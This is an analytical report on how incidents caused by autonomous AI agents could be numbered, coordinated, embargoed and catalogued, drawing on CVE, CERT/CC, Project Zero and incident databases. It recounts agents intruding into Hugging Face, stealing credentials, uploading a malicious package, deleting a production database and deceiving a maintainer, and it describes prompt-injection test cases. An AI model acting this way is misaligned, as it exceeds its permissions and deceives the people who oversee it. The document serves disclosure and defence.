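A leaked password usually doesn't qualify for a CVE number. The Hugging Face logins that OpenAI's agents found in a public dataset worked because they were valid. Their owners could replace them, but there was no product for a maker to repair. The same applies to the weak passwords in Anthropic's incidents if customers chose them. A password could qualify if a maker had shipped it with every copy of a product, because authorities should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. A defect that exposed passwords could also get a number.

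CVE numbers are least suited to cases where an agent deletes data using valid access. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database already had the access it needed, and Railway's interface worked as designed. The loss was serious, but a vulnerability also requires a weakness in a product.

The token is more likely than the deletion to qualify for a CVE record. The CVE Program tells authorities to treat default settings as vulnerabilities when they cause surprising or poorly documented security behaviour. The token's reach surprised PocketOS's founder. If that reach was a default that Railway had failed to document, a record would have been reasonable, especially as authorities should assign a number when they are still unsure after a good-faith effort. The record would have warned other Railway customers about their tokens, but it would not have mentioned the car-rental businesses that lost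 their bookings.

One could also argue that the agent itself is the defective product. That argument works for an ordinary bug, such as a coding agent that should ask before deleting anything but doesn't ask for certain commands. The maker can fix the agent, and outsiders can test the new version. The argument works much less well for a model's tendency to misjudge what it is allowed to do, because nobody has to exploit that tendency and it may not appear in every run.

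In AISI's follow-up experiments, its model attacked in 3 of 25 trials, or 12%, despite an added instruction not to. If the developer released a new version that still attacked at that rate, a tester would see no attacks in 24 runs about 5% of the time (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.047). The tester would therefore need at least 24 clean runs to be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen, and would still not know that it had reached zero. For most software flaws, a handful of attempts on the old and new versions is enough to confirm a fix.

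### Numbers for malicious packages

The public database OSV is a closer precedent for numbering events, because it gives an identifier to a malicious package that someone uploaded to a public registry, even when the registry's software has no flaw.

OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026), record MAL-2026-5324, covers version 0.9.120 of an existing Python package, into which an attacker had inserted code that stole passwords and keys. The record gives the publication date (6 June), the fingerprints of the malicious file, and a network address the attackers used. It credits the people and companies that identified or analysed the code, and attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP. It also lists a second identifier for the same case, PYSEC-2026-236, so that readers do not count it twice.

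The record doesn't name anyone who installed the file. Anyone who still has the file can compute its fingerprint, compare it with the one in the record, and then replace their passwords, all without telling OSV or anyone else that they installed it. Outsiders can also check the main claim by examining a saved copy of the file, although confirming who was behind the attack would be much harder.

Download counts can also show the scale of an attack without exposing victims. *Incident Report: LiteLLM/Telnyx supply-chain attacks* (2026), from the Python registry PyPI, lists more than 119,000 downloads of malicious versions of litellm, which the registry quarantined about two and a half hours after the upload. The report gives the identifiers for the attacks on both litellm and Telnyx but names nobody who downloaded the packages. As with mlflow-ui, the number of downloads is not the number of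 victims.

This protection covers only the people further down the chain. The maintainers of pyphetools were victims too, but the record has to name their package so that users can tell whether they installed it. An account of the 400 deleted hotel bookings could leave the reservation service unnamed, since the public would have no file to look for. Without a public file to examine, though, the evidence would have to come from private logs.

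CVE overlaps with these identifiers only slightly. The CVE Program's rules forbid assigning a number to general-purpose malicious code, which probably excludes the new package that Anthropic's agent created. An authority may, however, assign one to a legitimate product that someone has altered to be malicious. Fixed Intel's *CISA Adds One Known Exploited Vulnerability to Catalog* describes such a case, CVE-2026-33634, which covers malicious code in Aqua Security's Trivy. That number is useful because users can check which version they have and replace it, but there is no version to replace when an agent deletes someone's bookings.

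### Extending CVE or numbering events separately

The best argument for extending CVE to agents is that security teams already use it. CISA's listing gave US agencies a two-week deadline for the Artifactory flaw, and a new registry of agent events would take years to gain that kind of influence. The CVE rules could also change, because the programme must consider whether to update them if a consensus develops around an issue that resembles a vulnerability.

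So far, the CVE programme has treated AI products like any other technology. Three members of its board discussed this neutral approach in We Speak CVE's *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, and the August 2026 rules keep it. That revision's list of changes does not mention AI or agents. CVE numbers are therefore available for defects in AI products but not for an agent's misuse of a sound product.

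The CVE programme's workload is a reason for caution, because someone has to work out which of the submitted flaws matter most. Security Magazine reported that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that they were about a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier.

NIST does much of that work. It runs the US National Vulnerability Database and adds details such as severity scores to CVE records. Security Magazine quoted NIST as saying it had processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and could not keep up. The Hacker News' *NIST Limits CVE Enrichment* (2026) reported in April that NIST would mark unprocessed records from before March as "Not Scheduled" and would no longer routinely give its own severity score when the numbering authority had supplied one.

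Agent events would probably add few records to this load. METR had counted only 44 cases of misbehaving agents as of May, and even a thousand a year would be far fewer than the nearly 42,000 records that NIST processed in 2025. But each event could require far more work than an ordinary flaw, because someone would have to compare transcripts with server logs and contact the victim. The numbering authorities are set up to assess products, and most have no access to that evidence.

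The right to assign first is a more serious obstacle. Giving a product's maker the first decision makes sense for a flaw, because the maker knows the product and has to repair it. If the same rule applied to events, the agent's developer or operator would probably decide first whether its agent had caused damage. The reservation service would then have to argue for a number against the organiser that had deleted its bookings. A system for events should let the affected party, or a neutral body acting for it, request a number without the operator's approval.

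Separate identifiers are therefore the better choice, provided that they link to CVE records where an agent has used a flaw. Entries in CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* already state whether attackers are known to have used a flaw in ransomware campaigns. CISA could add a similar field for autonomous agents, which would tell defenders whether agents are known to have used a flaw without identifying a victim. CISA would need evidence from an operator before filling it in.

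An event number could also exist before anyone knew whose agent was responsible. Hugging Face could have obtained one for its notice of 16 July and marked the operator as unknown. OpenAI could have added its account under the same number on 21 July, and added links to the flaws as JFrog repaired them. Later corrections, including those about the earlier activity in May, would have appeared beside the statements they changed. Organization 1 could have remained unnamed, with a note on whether it agreed with OpenAI's account.

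## CERT coordination and embargoes: who is told, and when

An event number can link reports of the same incident, but somebody still has to decide whom to tell and when. People who find software flaws often leave those decisions to a coordinator, a neutral body that passes information between them and the people who must act on it. One of the oldest coordinators is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University.

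### From report to publication

A finder normally writes to the software's maker directly, and asks CERT/CC for help if the maker doesn't answer or if several makers have the same flaw. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* sets out what happens next. Staff analyse the report, try to verify it and decide whether to take the case. If they take it, they try to reach the maker and pass on the report in confidence. Unless they negotiate another date, they plan to publish 45 days after their first attempt at contact, whether or not the maker has replied.

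One or two weeks before the disclosure date, CERT/CC sends the maker and the finder a draft of its public notice, with the flaw's CVE number, for comment. On that date, CERT/CC may publish the notice, and the maker or the finder typically publishes an advisory too. CERT/CC considers the finder's views but makes the final decision about its notice, and sometimes doesn't publish one.

In the hotel case, a researcher who noticed that the connector's tokens gave access to everyone's bookings could report the flaw to CERT/CC. Staff could confirm it with two test accounts, ask the company behind the connector to fix it, and warn other companies that used the same token software. But the people who can write the patch are told first, and no step in the process involves looking for the reservation service that has already lost 400 bookings.

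### Marking how far information may travel

The people a coordinator tells work for different employers and may need to tell their own colleagues or customers. Many security teams therefore label their messages using the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. The current version has five labels.

| Label | Who may see the information | Example from the hotel case |
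|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the people who received it directly | The full transcript, for the investigator comparing it with the server log |
| AMBER+STRICT | Colleagues in the recipient's organisation who need it | The unrepaired flaw in the tokens, for the connector's engineers |
| AMBER | Those colleagues, and clients of the organisation who need it | The list of deleted bookings, for the reservation service and its hotels |
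| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | The agent's network address, for security teams at the connector's other customers |
| CLEAR | Anyone | The public event report |

The difference between the two AMBER labels would matter to the hotels. If the organiser marked the list of bookings AMBER+STRICT, the reservation service would need permission from the company whose agent had deleted them before telling hotels which guests had lost their rooms. The labels work by agreement and nothing enforces them, so the service could ignore this one. An operator should let a victim share anything that concerns the victim's own systems, so that the victim doesn't have to choose between asking permission and ignoring the label.

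A group can also agree on tighter terms than the label requires. Linux-distros is a private mailing list where the security staff of Linux distributions, which are versions of the Linux operating system, hear about flaws before the public does. The list's rules, Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, treat its messages as AMBER but forbid members to tell clients or other parts of their own company. Members also may not ship an unexplained fix early, since it could reveal the flaw. Anyone who leaks information must urgently tell the finder and the list, then investigate how far it spread.

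FIRST's definitions include risks to reputation among the reasons for restricting information. Under Openwall's rules, this means risks to the software's users, not to the member's own organisation. Operators could usefully adopt the same reading. The conference organiser could then restrict a message to protect the guests' data, but not to spare itself embarrassment.

### Why the embargoes differ in length

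In October 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after they were reported, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). The current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps this period but allows earlier or later publication in unusual circumstances, for instance if attackers are already using the flaw or if the repair requires a change to a technical standard. The aim is to balance the public's need to know with the makers' need for time. Critics attacked the compromise from both sides. Government Technology quoted Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, as saying "the bad guys don't need 45 days".

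Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives makers a longer deadline of 90 days (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the maker releases a fix within that time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix so that users can install it first. A flaw fixed on day 20 becomes public on day 50, and one fixed on day 85 on day 115. If there is no fix, the team publishes the details on day 90 while every user is still exposed, which gives the maker a strong reason to hurry.

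The linux-distros list allows embargoes of at most 14 days and prefers fewer than seven. It can be this strict because a fix often exists by the time its members hear of a flaw. Someone who finds a flaw in the Linux kernel must wait for the kernel developers' fix before telling the list, and the distributions then need only a few days to test and package it. In January 2025, for example, patches for six flaws in rsync, a program for copying files, reached the list about five days before the public announcement (Openwall logged 4.82 days).

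Some embargoes exceed the 14-day limit. Openwall's figures for January to October 2026 cover 139 reports, with a median embargo of 6.73 days. At least one embargo ran past 14 days in every month except October, and the longest lasted nearly 58 days.

### Shorter embargoes since AI

A long embargo makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime, which is harder to believe when many people can search the same code with similar AI models. In April 2026, the open-source developer Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was sorely tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as trivial for others to find, and to give up on embargoes for them. Coopersmith (2026), replying in the mailing-list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, wrote that developers of the Linux kernel and of three programs that run the internet's address system seemed to agree.

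A public fix can also end an embargo by accident. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) recounts how Hyunwoo Kim realised that the repairs for the Linux flaw Copy Fail were insufficient. He posted a better patch publicly but explained its importance only to a closed list of security engineers. Somebody else noticed the change, worked out what it was for and made the flaw public. An AI model can read every public change to a program, so quiet fixes are likely to give away more flaws.

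In a message that Greg KH (2026) quoted in the same thread, the maintainer Willy Tarreau said he had predicted the end of embargoes months earlier. He said he now releases fixes with unneeded details left out of their descriptions. Yves-Alexis Perez objected that this makes people who package the software for others miss fixes they need.

GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux, cut its embargo from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported on or after 1 August. When its maintainers fixed a flaw during the embargo, they usually did so within 30 days, and outside volunteers sometimes fixed flaws once they were public. GNOME thought the shorter period would be better even without the flood of AI-generated reports. It rejected the Linux kernel's practice of immediately publishing reports that seem to come from AI, calling it extreme and unkind to maintainers. Coopersmith quoted a reply from the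 developer Sebastian Pipping, who thought 30 days was too short and hoped no other project would adopt the same limit.

Reports to linux-distros rose from three in January to 22 in October, while the median embargo fell from 6.81 days to 5.03. The monthly numbers are small and fluctuate, but they fit the same move towards shorter embargoes.

### Reporting Transparency

Project Zero kept its 90-day deadline, but under a trial policy called Reporting Transparency, which started on 29 July 2025, it announces that it has reported a flaw within about a week of doing so. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public tracker, lists a reference number, the maker, the product, the date of the report and the date on which the 90 days expire. One entry shows that the team reported a flaw in Apple's "macOS Frameworks" on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The entry doesn't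 describe the flaw or its severity.

Willis (2025), announcing the trial for Project Zero, explained that a fix is often delayed between companies. A chip maker may repair its driver, the software that runs the chip, and send the new version to phone makers. Phone owners are still exposed until the phone maker builds the fix into an update and they install it. Under the old policy, a phone maker might not know that a fix was coming. With the tracker, the phone maker can see that Project Zero has reported a flaw in a driver it uses, ask the chip maker about it and assign staff to the update.

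SecurityWeek's *Google Project Zero Tackles Upstream Patch Gap With New Policy* reported an expectation that the trial would not affect attacks on new flaws. That is plausible for an entry like "macOS Frameworks", which covers a huge amount of code, but less plausible for a small program with one obvious weak point. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings because the policy puts public pressure on makers, but users can't tell a trivial flaw from a dangerous one and have no patch to install yet.

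An agent event could have a similar public entry, but with different fields. Project Zero names the maker because the maker has to repair the flaw. In an agent event, the operator has to answer for the damage, so the entry should name the operator and leave out the victim.

| Project Zero's field | Equivalent for an agent event | Entry for the hotel case |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Event number | An assigned number |
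| Reported to | Operator, or "unknown" | The conference organiser |
| Product | Agent and model, once established | The organiser's calendar agent; model to follow |
| Date reported | Dates of discovery and of private notices | Discovered and sent on Wednesday |
| Deadline | Date of the first public report | The following Wednesday |
| None | Number of affected parties found and reached | One found, one reached; search continuing |

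The entry should also not name the platform until it has closed the route the agent used. An attacker learns very little from "a flaw in macOS Frameworks", but "an agent deleted records through this connector" practically shows them that the tokens are the way in. The operator's name can also help identify the victim. OpenAI deals with so many companies that naming it hardly narrows the search, but a small conference organiser may use only one reservation service. The entry could describe such an organiser by its type of business until the victim agrees to more.

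If OpenAI had posted such an entry on 21 July, listing one affected party and saying that its search was continuing, readers would have known from the start that the list was incomplete. OpenAI could then have raised the number a week later, when it disclosed the accounts on four other services. Entries would also help people who come across an agent's traces by chance. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers kept finding more sites where rogue agents had gathered after the story of the German wiki broke. With a public list, they could have checked whether an operator had already acknowledged a site's traces or whether nobody had reported them.

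Project Zero can make its announcements because it is the finder and doesn't need the maker's permission. Anthropic and AISI found their own agents' damage, so those cases had no independent finder to post an entry. A list of agent events would need to accept entries from victims and coordinators too.

### How long the operators took

The three operators had no agreed timetable, and their intervals are hard to compare because each starts from a different kind of discovery. In the table, OpenAI's interval starts on the day it connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion (20 July), Anthropic's on the day it had identified its three cases (24 July), and AISI's on the day of its alert (28 July).

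| Case | Start of the activity to discovery | Discovery to private notice | Discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 9 days from the first compromise of production systems | 0 days | 1 day |
| OpenAI, accounts on four other services | About 11 days for the account at Organization 1 | Notices still going out on day 8 | 8 days |
| Anthropic, three organisations | About three months for the earliest | 3 days; one organisation still out of reach on day 6 | 6 days |
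| AISI, GitHub and other affected parties | 3 days | Before publication for GitHub; no exact dates given | 7 days |

OpenAI's interval of zero days is less impressive than it looks, because Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and on 20 July learned only who was responsible. Both of OpenAI's intervals would be a day longer if counted from its first alert on 19 July.

Anthropic's three-day delay mattered more because the two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. The delay fell over a weekend. Even after three months, two more days can matter, because stolen credentials can still be used and other intruders seem to have been in one of the companies' systems.

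Neither AISI's summary nor SC Media's account of the full technical report gives the dates of AISI's private notices. AISI could have sent them within hours of the alert or just before publication, and the difference would matter a great deal to a victim. An event report should give the date of each notice, even when it leaves out the recipient's name.

The law firm Lowenstein, which compared the three disclosures, also counted the time before discovery and found "days", "months" and "less than four days". For most victims, this was the longest wait. A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't shorten it, so an operator that rarely checks its transcripts could meet every deadline and still leave victims uninformed for months.

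OpenAI was much faster to report the software flaw. On 6 July, one day after discovering the break-in on its package server, it reported the flaw to JFrog. Security teams have decades of practice in reporting flaws and know whom to contact, but OpenAI had no such routine for disclosing the wider incident. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that the company intended to publish more details but had given no timeline. The technical report came out 33 days later.

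### Why an event can't wait for a patch

An embargo withholds information about a software flaw from the public, but the software's maker is told immediately. Users are at risk while they wait, and in return they get a patch at about the time attackers learn of the flaw. After an agent has caused damage, the victim suffers the harm, as users do, but it is also in the maker's position: only the victim can restore its data and change its passwords, so making it wait delays the repair.

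If the 400 deleted bookings were spread evenly over the next 40 days, ten guests a day would arrive to find no room. A notice after seven days would be too late for 70 of them, and one after CERT/CC's 45 days would be too late for all 400.

An embargo on an event may also have no natural end. Embargo periods for flaws depend on how long makers need to write a fix and users need to install it. A patch can't restore lost bookings, and a company can truthfully say for months that it is still investigating. Meanwhile, evidence disappears. Lowenstein advises companies to check which of an agent's records would still be available after 90 days. If the connector deletes its server logs after 30 days, a 45-day embargo would end 15 days after the best evidence was deleted.

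The operator's incentives are a more serious problem. When a researcher finds a flaw, the researcher usually wants to publish it and the maker usually wants more time. A deadline settles the dispute because the researcher can publish without the maker's consent. An operator that discovers damage by its own agent is both the finder and the party with a reputation to protect. Delay gives it time to prepare a favourable account, and nobody else may know enough to object. OpenAI left the German wiki out of its August report. Anthropic, by contrast, published within six days although no victim had contacted it, but victims shouldn't have to depend on an operator's willingness to disclose embarrassing information.

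An operator can publish an event report while withholding the flaw involved. This addresses the usual argument for a longer silence, that the report might expose an unrepaired flaw. In its 21 July account, OpenAI called the software its models had exploited only a third-party proxy and cache for packages. It identified the software as Artifactory a week later. The public therefore learned of the intrusion 22 days before JFrog published the record for CVE-2026-66384.

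### A short embargo while other victims are found

Once an operator has told the victims it knows about, waiting a few days before publishing can protect victims it hasn't found yet, because publication prompts curious people and criminals to look for whatever the agent left behind. For example, some of the files that OpenAI's agents had stored at Organization 1 were publicly accessible. If OpenAI had described the account before having the files removed, somebody else could have downloaded them.

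OpenAI published after one day, before it had disclosed the other services or finished notifying them. Their users' exposed passwords were still a risk, although there is no evidence that anybody used the announcement to find them. OpenAI had a good reason to hurry, since Hugging Face's users had already waited five days to learn who had broken in. When the public doesn't yet know about an event at all, a slightly longer delay does less harm.

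The benefit of delaying publication shrinks quickly. Suppose an agent has damaged ten companies, and the operator identifies six of them on the first day, nine by the end of the week and the tenth after two months. Waiting a week lets three more companies get private notices before the news breaks, but waiting the full two months adds only one more, and that company might have found the damage itself from a public report that included the agent's network address. Anthropic was right to publish while it could not yet reach one organisation, but including some indicators of compromise would have given that organisation a better chance of finding the damage.

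Seven days from discovery is a reasonable limit for the first public report, though the law may require telling authorities sooner. Anthropic and AISI both met this limit without a rule requiring them to. A coordinator could allow one extension to 14 days for a specific reason, such as credentials that still work, but the operator shouldn't be able to extend the embargo by itself. CERT/CC may publish a flaw early if it sees significant evidence that someone is exploiting it. Similarly, an embargo on an event should end early if others start using what the agent left behind.

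The embargo should never bind the victim. If a victim has to wait for an operator's approval before warning its own customers, the embargo protects the operator rather than the victim and its customers. Hugging Face needed nobody's approval to publish its notice, so its users could change their tokens as soon as it appeared.

A coordinator would also make it easier to get a stranger to read an alarming message. Anthropic couldn't reach one organisation in three. AISI did better with GitHub's help, because GitHub could contact its own users and had a reason to write to them. CERT/CC already spends much of its time looking for the right person at companies that don't answer, and a message from a known security body is less likely to look like a fraud.

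The organiser would discover the deletion of the 400 bookings on Wednesday and phone the reservation service that morning with the times and the account involved. The connector would cancel the token and search its logs. By Friday the connector might find two more reservation services with missing records, and the coordinator would help contact them over the weekend. The organiser would publish its report the following Wednesday, giving the agent's network address and the number of companies affected, but not their names. A fourth service might read the report that afternoon, search its own logs for the address and find that its bookings were missing too.

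## AI incident databases: records built from public reports

A year after an event report comes out, most people will need a catalogue to find it. Several organisations keep public catalogues of harm involving AI. They work mainly from published reports, so they can organise the evidence about an event but seldom add to it.

### How editors build an entry

The AI Incident Database records public allegations of harm or near harm, and lists the PocketOS deletion as number 1469. Anyone can submit a source, such as a news story or a company's announcement. The database's human editors follow the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). They do not independently judge every factual claim.

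An editor first saves the source and its text as a "report", then checks whether it belongs to an existing incident. The editor normally adds a second newspaper's story or a later lawsuit to the existing incident. To create a new incident, the editor must be able to say what happened and to whom, and the harm must be one that probably would not have happened in the same way without the AI.

Near harm counts if something outside the system prevented the damage. A bank employee who stops a transfer during a voice-cloning scam is an outside factor, but a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually isn't. By this test, AISI's case qualifies even if nobody was harmed, because a student and a maintainer kept the malicious code out of the project.

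The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, using "reportedly" or "allegedly" where the evidence warrants it. Readers can tell from these words that the editors are passing on a claim, but not how good the evidence is. If two entries turn out to describe the same event, the editors redirect one entry's number to the other's so that old references still work.

### Entry 1628 and Anthropic's own post

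The editors gave each of Anthropic's three July incidents its own number, and later did the same for the fourth. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) covers the malicious package on PyPI. The editors created this entry on 8 August, nine days after Anthropic's announcement.

| Detail | Anthropic's post, 30 July | Entry 1628 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the event | Not given | 30 July, marked as a fallback | PyPI's change log: 18 July |
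| Time online | Roughly one hour | About an hour | Anthropic, 10 September: less than an hour |
| Systems that ran the package | 15 | 15 | Anthropic, September: all probably belonged to security companies |
| Damage to the security company | Agent took credentials and used them to go further | The same | Anthropic, September: agent also reached a live database |
| Agent's beliefs | It thought PyPI was part of the simulation | Not mentioned | Anthropic, September: the July claims were too strong |

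The editors summarised the post accurately and, whether by luck or judgment, were right to leave out the agent's beliefs. They also attached an abridged version of Anthropic's September assessment that covers all four incidents. But they left the entry's date at 30 July. Under their own rules, they should use the date of the event if possible and a publication date only as a last resort, so they should now change it to 18 July. The current date puts the upload six days after Anthropic discovered it.

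The entry lists 16 reports, but two are Anthropic's own and most of the other 14 are news stories about its announcement. The entry doesn't include PyPI's records. The database could also show how many parties provided their own evidence. For this entry, that number would be one, or two if the editors added PyPI's records.

The AI Incident Database's editors kept the victims anonymous by creating a shared label for the unidentified companies in Anthropic's tests. However, the entry on the research model that scanned 9,000 targets leaves out part of the damage. It describes how the agent stopped after recognising that a company's system was real, but does not mention the remote-control script that the agent had inserted there.

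### The entries on Hugging Face and AISI

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026) collects 12 reports on the Hugging Face intrusion, including accounts from both companies and the reconstruction by Swarm traces. Its editors added a chronology that runs to 25 September. They dated the incident 11 July and explained that they inferred the date from Hugging Face's reference to a weekend.

The 12 reports do not include the review by METR and Redwood Research, the only review by outsiders who had read the agents' transcripts. The description mentions test solutions but not the private code or user data that OpenAI later said its agents had taken. The entry lists only OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed parties, omitting Modal's customer and the people whose accounts the agents used.

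AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* (2026) correctly separates the developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, from AISI, which ran the test. It dates the start to 26 July, although AISI gave 25 July. In a sentence generated from the entry's fields, the agents are said to have "harmed" software developers, but according to the entry's description, AISI found no real-world harm. The two conflict because the database uses the same field for people who were harmed and people who nearly were.

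The description does not name the student or the maintainer, which protects the maintainer. But it credits AISI with detecting and containing the activity and leaves out the people who stopped the attack.

### The OECD's machine-written entries

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, mostly uses software to turn news reports into incident records. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each AI-related group as an incident, meaning actual harm, or a hazard, meaning harm that could plausibly follow. They also classify the individual articles, and the most common label is used.

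Another model writes the title and summary from three articles from different, highly ranked outlets. The software then finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and a model checks whether any of them describes the same event. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

The software adds articles to an entry for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". That window is too short for the Hugging Face intrusion, which was still in the news in September.

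The monitor has at least ten entries that cover that intrusion wholly or in part. The first is OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), dated 20 July, before the public knew whose agent it was. By 6 September, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) had combined the intrusion with the wiki episode. The four-day limit cannot explain all the duplicates, because two entries are both dated 28 July. The comparison of summaries should have caught those.

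Some entries contradict the evidence. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, states that "no customer data was stolen". Hugging Face had not finished checking by then, and OpenAI later reported that its agents had taken private data from a user's account. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates the intrusion to 22 July, nine days after it ended. The software writes each summary when it adds the entry, so a new fact is more likely to lead to another entry than to a correction of the old one.

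The software also merged separate events. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combines cases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta because Alabama had opened an investigation. Lowenstein warned that conflating the summer's disclosures would lead companies to fix the wrong things, since the causes were different.

### A "British government lab"

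AISI's test appears in two OECD entries. One of them, *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026), dated 5 August, lists a Meta model among the cases AISI revealed, but AISI's report covers only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The AI Incident Database has a separate entry for Meta's case.

The entry of 20 August followed the Reuters interview with the student. The OECD software's summary described the agent as "developed by a British government lab". AISI had run the agent, but the model in that attack was Anthropic's Mythos 5. The summary names neither Anthropic nor AISI, so a search for incidents involving either could miss it. Someone counting incidents by developer would attribute this one to the British government, which had only tested the model. The summary names the student, who had agreed to be interviewed.

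The reasons for the label "incident" also differ between the two entries. On 5 August, the software labelled the attack an incident because of the attempt alone, while recording that it had done no successful harm. On 20 August, the reason was that the agent had caused harm by deceiving people. AISI had found no evidence of real-world harm, which points towards a hazard under the OECD's own definitions, although deceiving the maintainer and trying to discredit the student could be considered harms in themselves. Classifications that depend on which news story the software processed are a weak basis for statistics.

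A human editor could have quickly corrected the developer listed in the entry by checking AISI's report. The OECD's approach is better for detecting events quickly across many countries. For example, the OECD had an entry on Hugging Face the day before OpenAI came forward. Its entries are best used to find the original sources.

### AIAAIC and MITRE's confidential exchange

People also curate the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository by hand. Like the AI Incident Database, it accepts submissions from the public. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident, which covers events that cause harm or potentially cause it. The attack that AISI's agent attempted would therefore qualify whether or not it hurt anyone. But the definition also requires that the event "becomes public", so it excludes events known only to an operator and its victim.

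MITRE, the American non-profit that operates the CVE programme, set up a channel for sharing information that companies will not publish. According to MITRE (2024), a group of trusted contributors exchanges protected, anonymised data about incidents. Anyone can submit a case, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of the group. The records use STIX, an existing format for exchanging information about cyberattacks. They can cover the AI components involved, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. MITRE planned to share incidents faster and to produce reproducible reports of AI vulnerabilities (MITRE, 2025).

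In the hotel case, the connector company could report the deletion of the 400 bookings without naming the reservation service. Security teams at similar companies could then check their own tokens. The field for an attacker would be hard to fill in, since nobody had attacked anything. Hotels outside the group would learn nothing from the record, and the public would not know it existed. Members would also find it hard to tell whether two anonymised submissions described the same event. A confidential exchange can help defenders prevent another incident, but outsiders cannot use it to check an operator's public account.

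### The Agent Incident Registry

A newer collection covers only events involving agents and similar autonomous systems. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, CVE records, companies' disclosures, court documents and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record needed a retrievable source and a supporting word-for-word quotation. They set aside another 52 leads without these.

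Their main analysis covers 336 of the 487 records, those in which a generative AI agent itself acted. It excludes other kinds of AI, such as driverless cars, and cases where the AI was only the target of an attack or a person acted on what it had written. If an agent advised a clerk to delete the 400 bookings and the clerk did so, the case would be excluded. This distinction matters because restricting the agent's permissions would not have stopped the clerk.

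Kumar and colleagues also separate realised harm from demonstrated capability. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing, which is realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry classes this as a demonstration because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

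Finally, the registry records how each event became public. This turned out to predict almost perfectly whether anyone had been harmed.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack, or an attempt, in real use | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| A system failed without any attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| A researcher or company disclosed a flaw | 199 | 2 (1%) |
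| Researchers demonstrated an attack | 86 | 3 (3%) |

Of the 336 main records, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. This share depends on the mix of sources, so it does not measure the chance that an agent's failure hurts someone. One website that publishes security research was the first source for 75 of the records, none of which involved realised harm. Without that site, the share rises to 31% (81 of 261). Without the ten largest sources, it rises to 40%.

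The same problem affects a more alarming result. Realised harm appears in 8% of the records about assistants, which do little on their own, and in 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. But 76 of the 83 records about assistants are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous systems. Among the remaining records, which describe failures and attacks in real use, realised harm appears in 6 of 7 for assistants (86%) and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous systems (91%). Seven records are far too few to establish a difference, so these figures can't show that greater autonomy is more dangerous, though it may well be.

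### What the comparison with InjecAgent found

Kumar and colleagues built the registry partly to find gaps in safety tests. They compared it with InjecAgent, a test that combines 17 tools an agent might use with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases. In every case, an attacker hides an instruction in material that a tool returns to the agent. The researchers mapped these cases to three of the registry's 12 kinds of system: coding agents, browser agents and workplace assistants.

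None of InjecAgent's 1,054 cases tests what an agent does when nobody is attacking it. An agent could pass them all and still delete a customer's database while trying to clean up. The registry has 92 records of incidents without an attack on the agent, 87 of them with realised harm. Under the registry's rules, the Hugging Face intrusion would belong with these 92, because no outsider had planted an instruction that triggered the agents' actions.

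InjecAgent was designed to test one type of attack, so this gap isn't a failure on its part. Kumar and colleagues examined only one set of tests in this way, so the result doesn't establish that the whole field has the same gap. They also warn against setting priorities by counting records. Anyone relying on InjecAgent alone can still use the comparison to identify a kind of test to add, in which an agent does ordinary tasks with excessive permissions or confusing data and there is no attacker.

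### What a registry number proves

One curator made or settled the initial labels. A second person checked all 487 records but could see those labels, so the study has no measure of how often two people would independently agree. The curator marked 113 records as debatable on whether the agent itself had acted. Depending on how these are classified, anywhere from 27% to 42% of the records in which an agent acted could involve realised harm.

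Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. The company could benefit if agents look dangerous or existing tests look inadequate, and its staff chose the sources and the labels. In their favour, they repeatedly warn against reading the 24% as a measure of risk. They also planned a correction process independent of the company, but it was not yet running when they froze the data.

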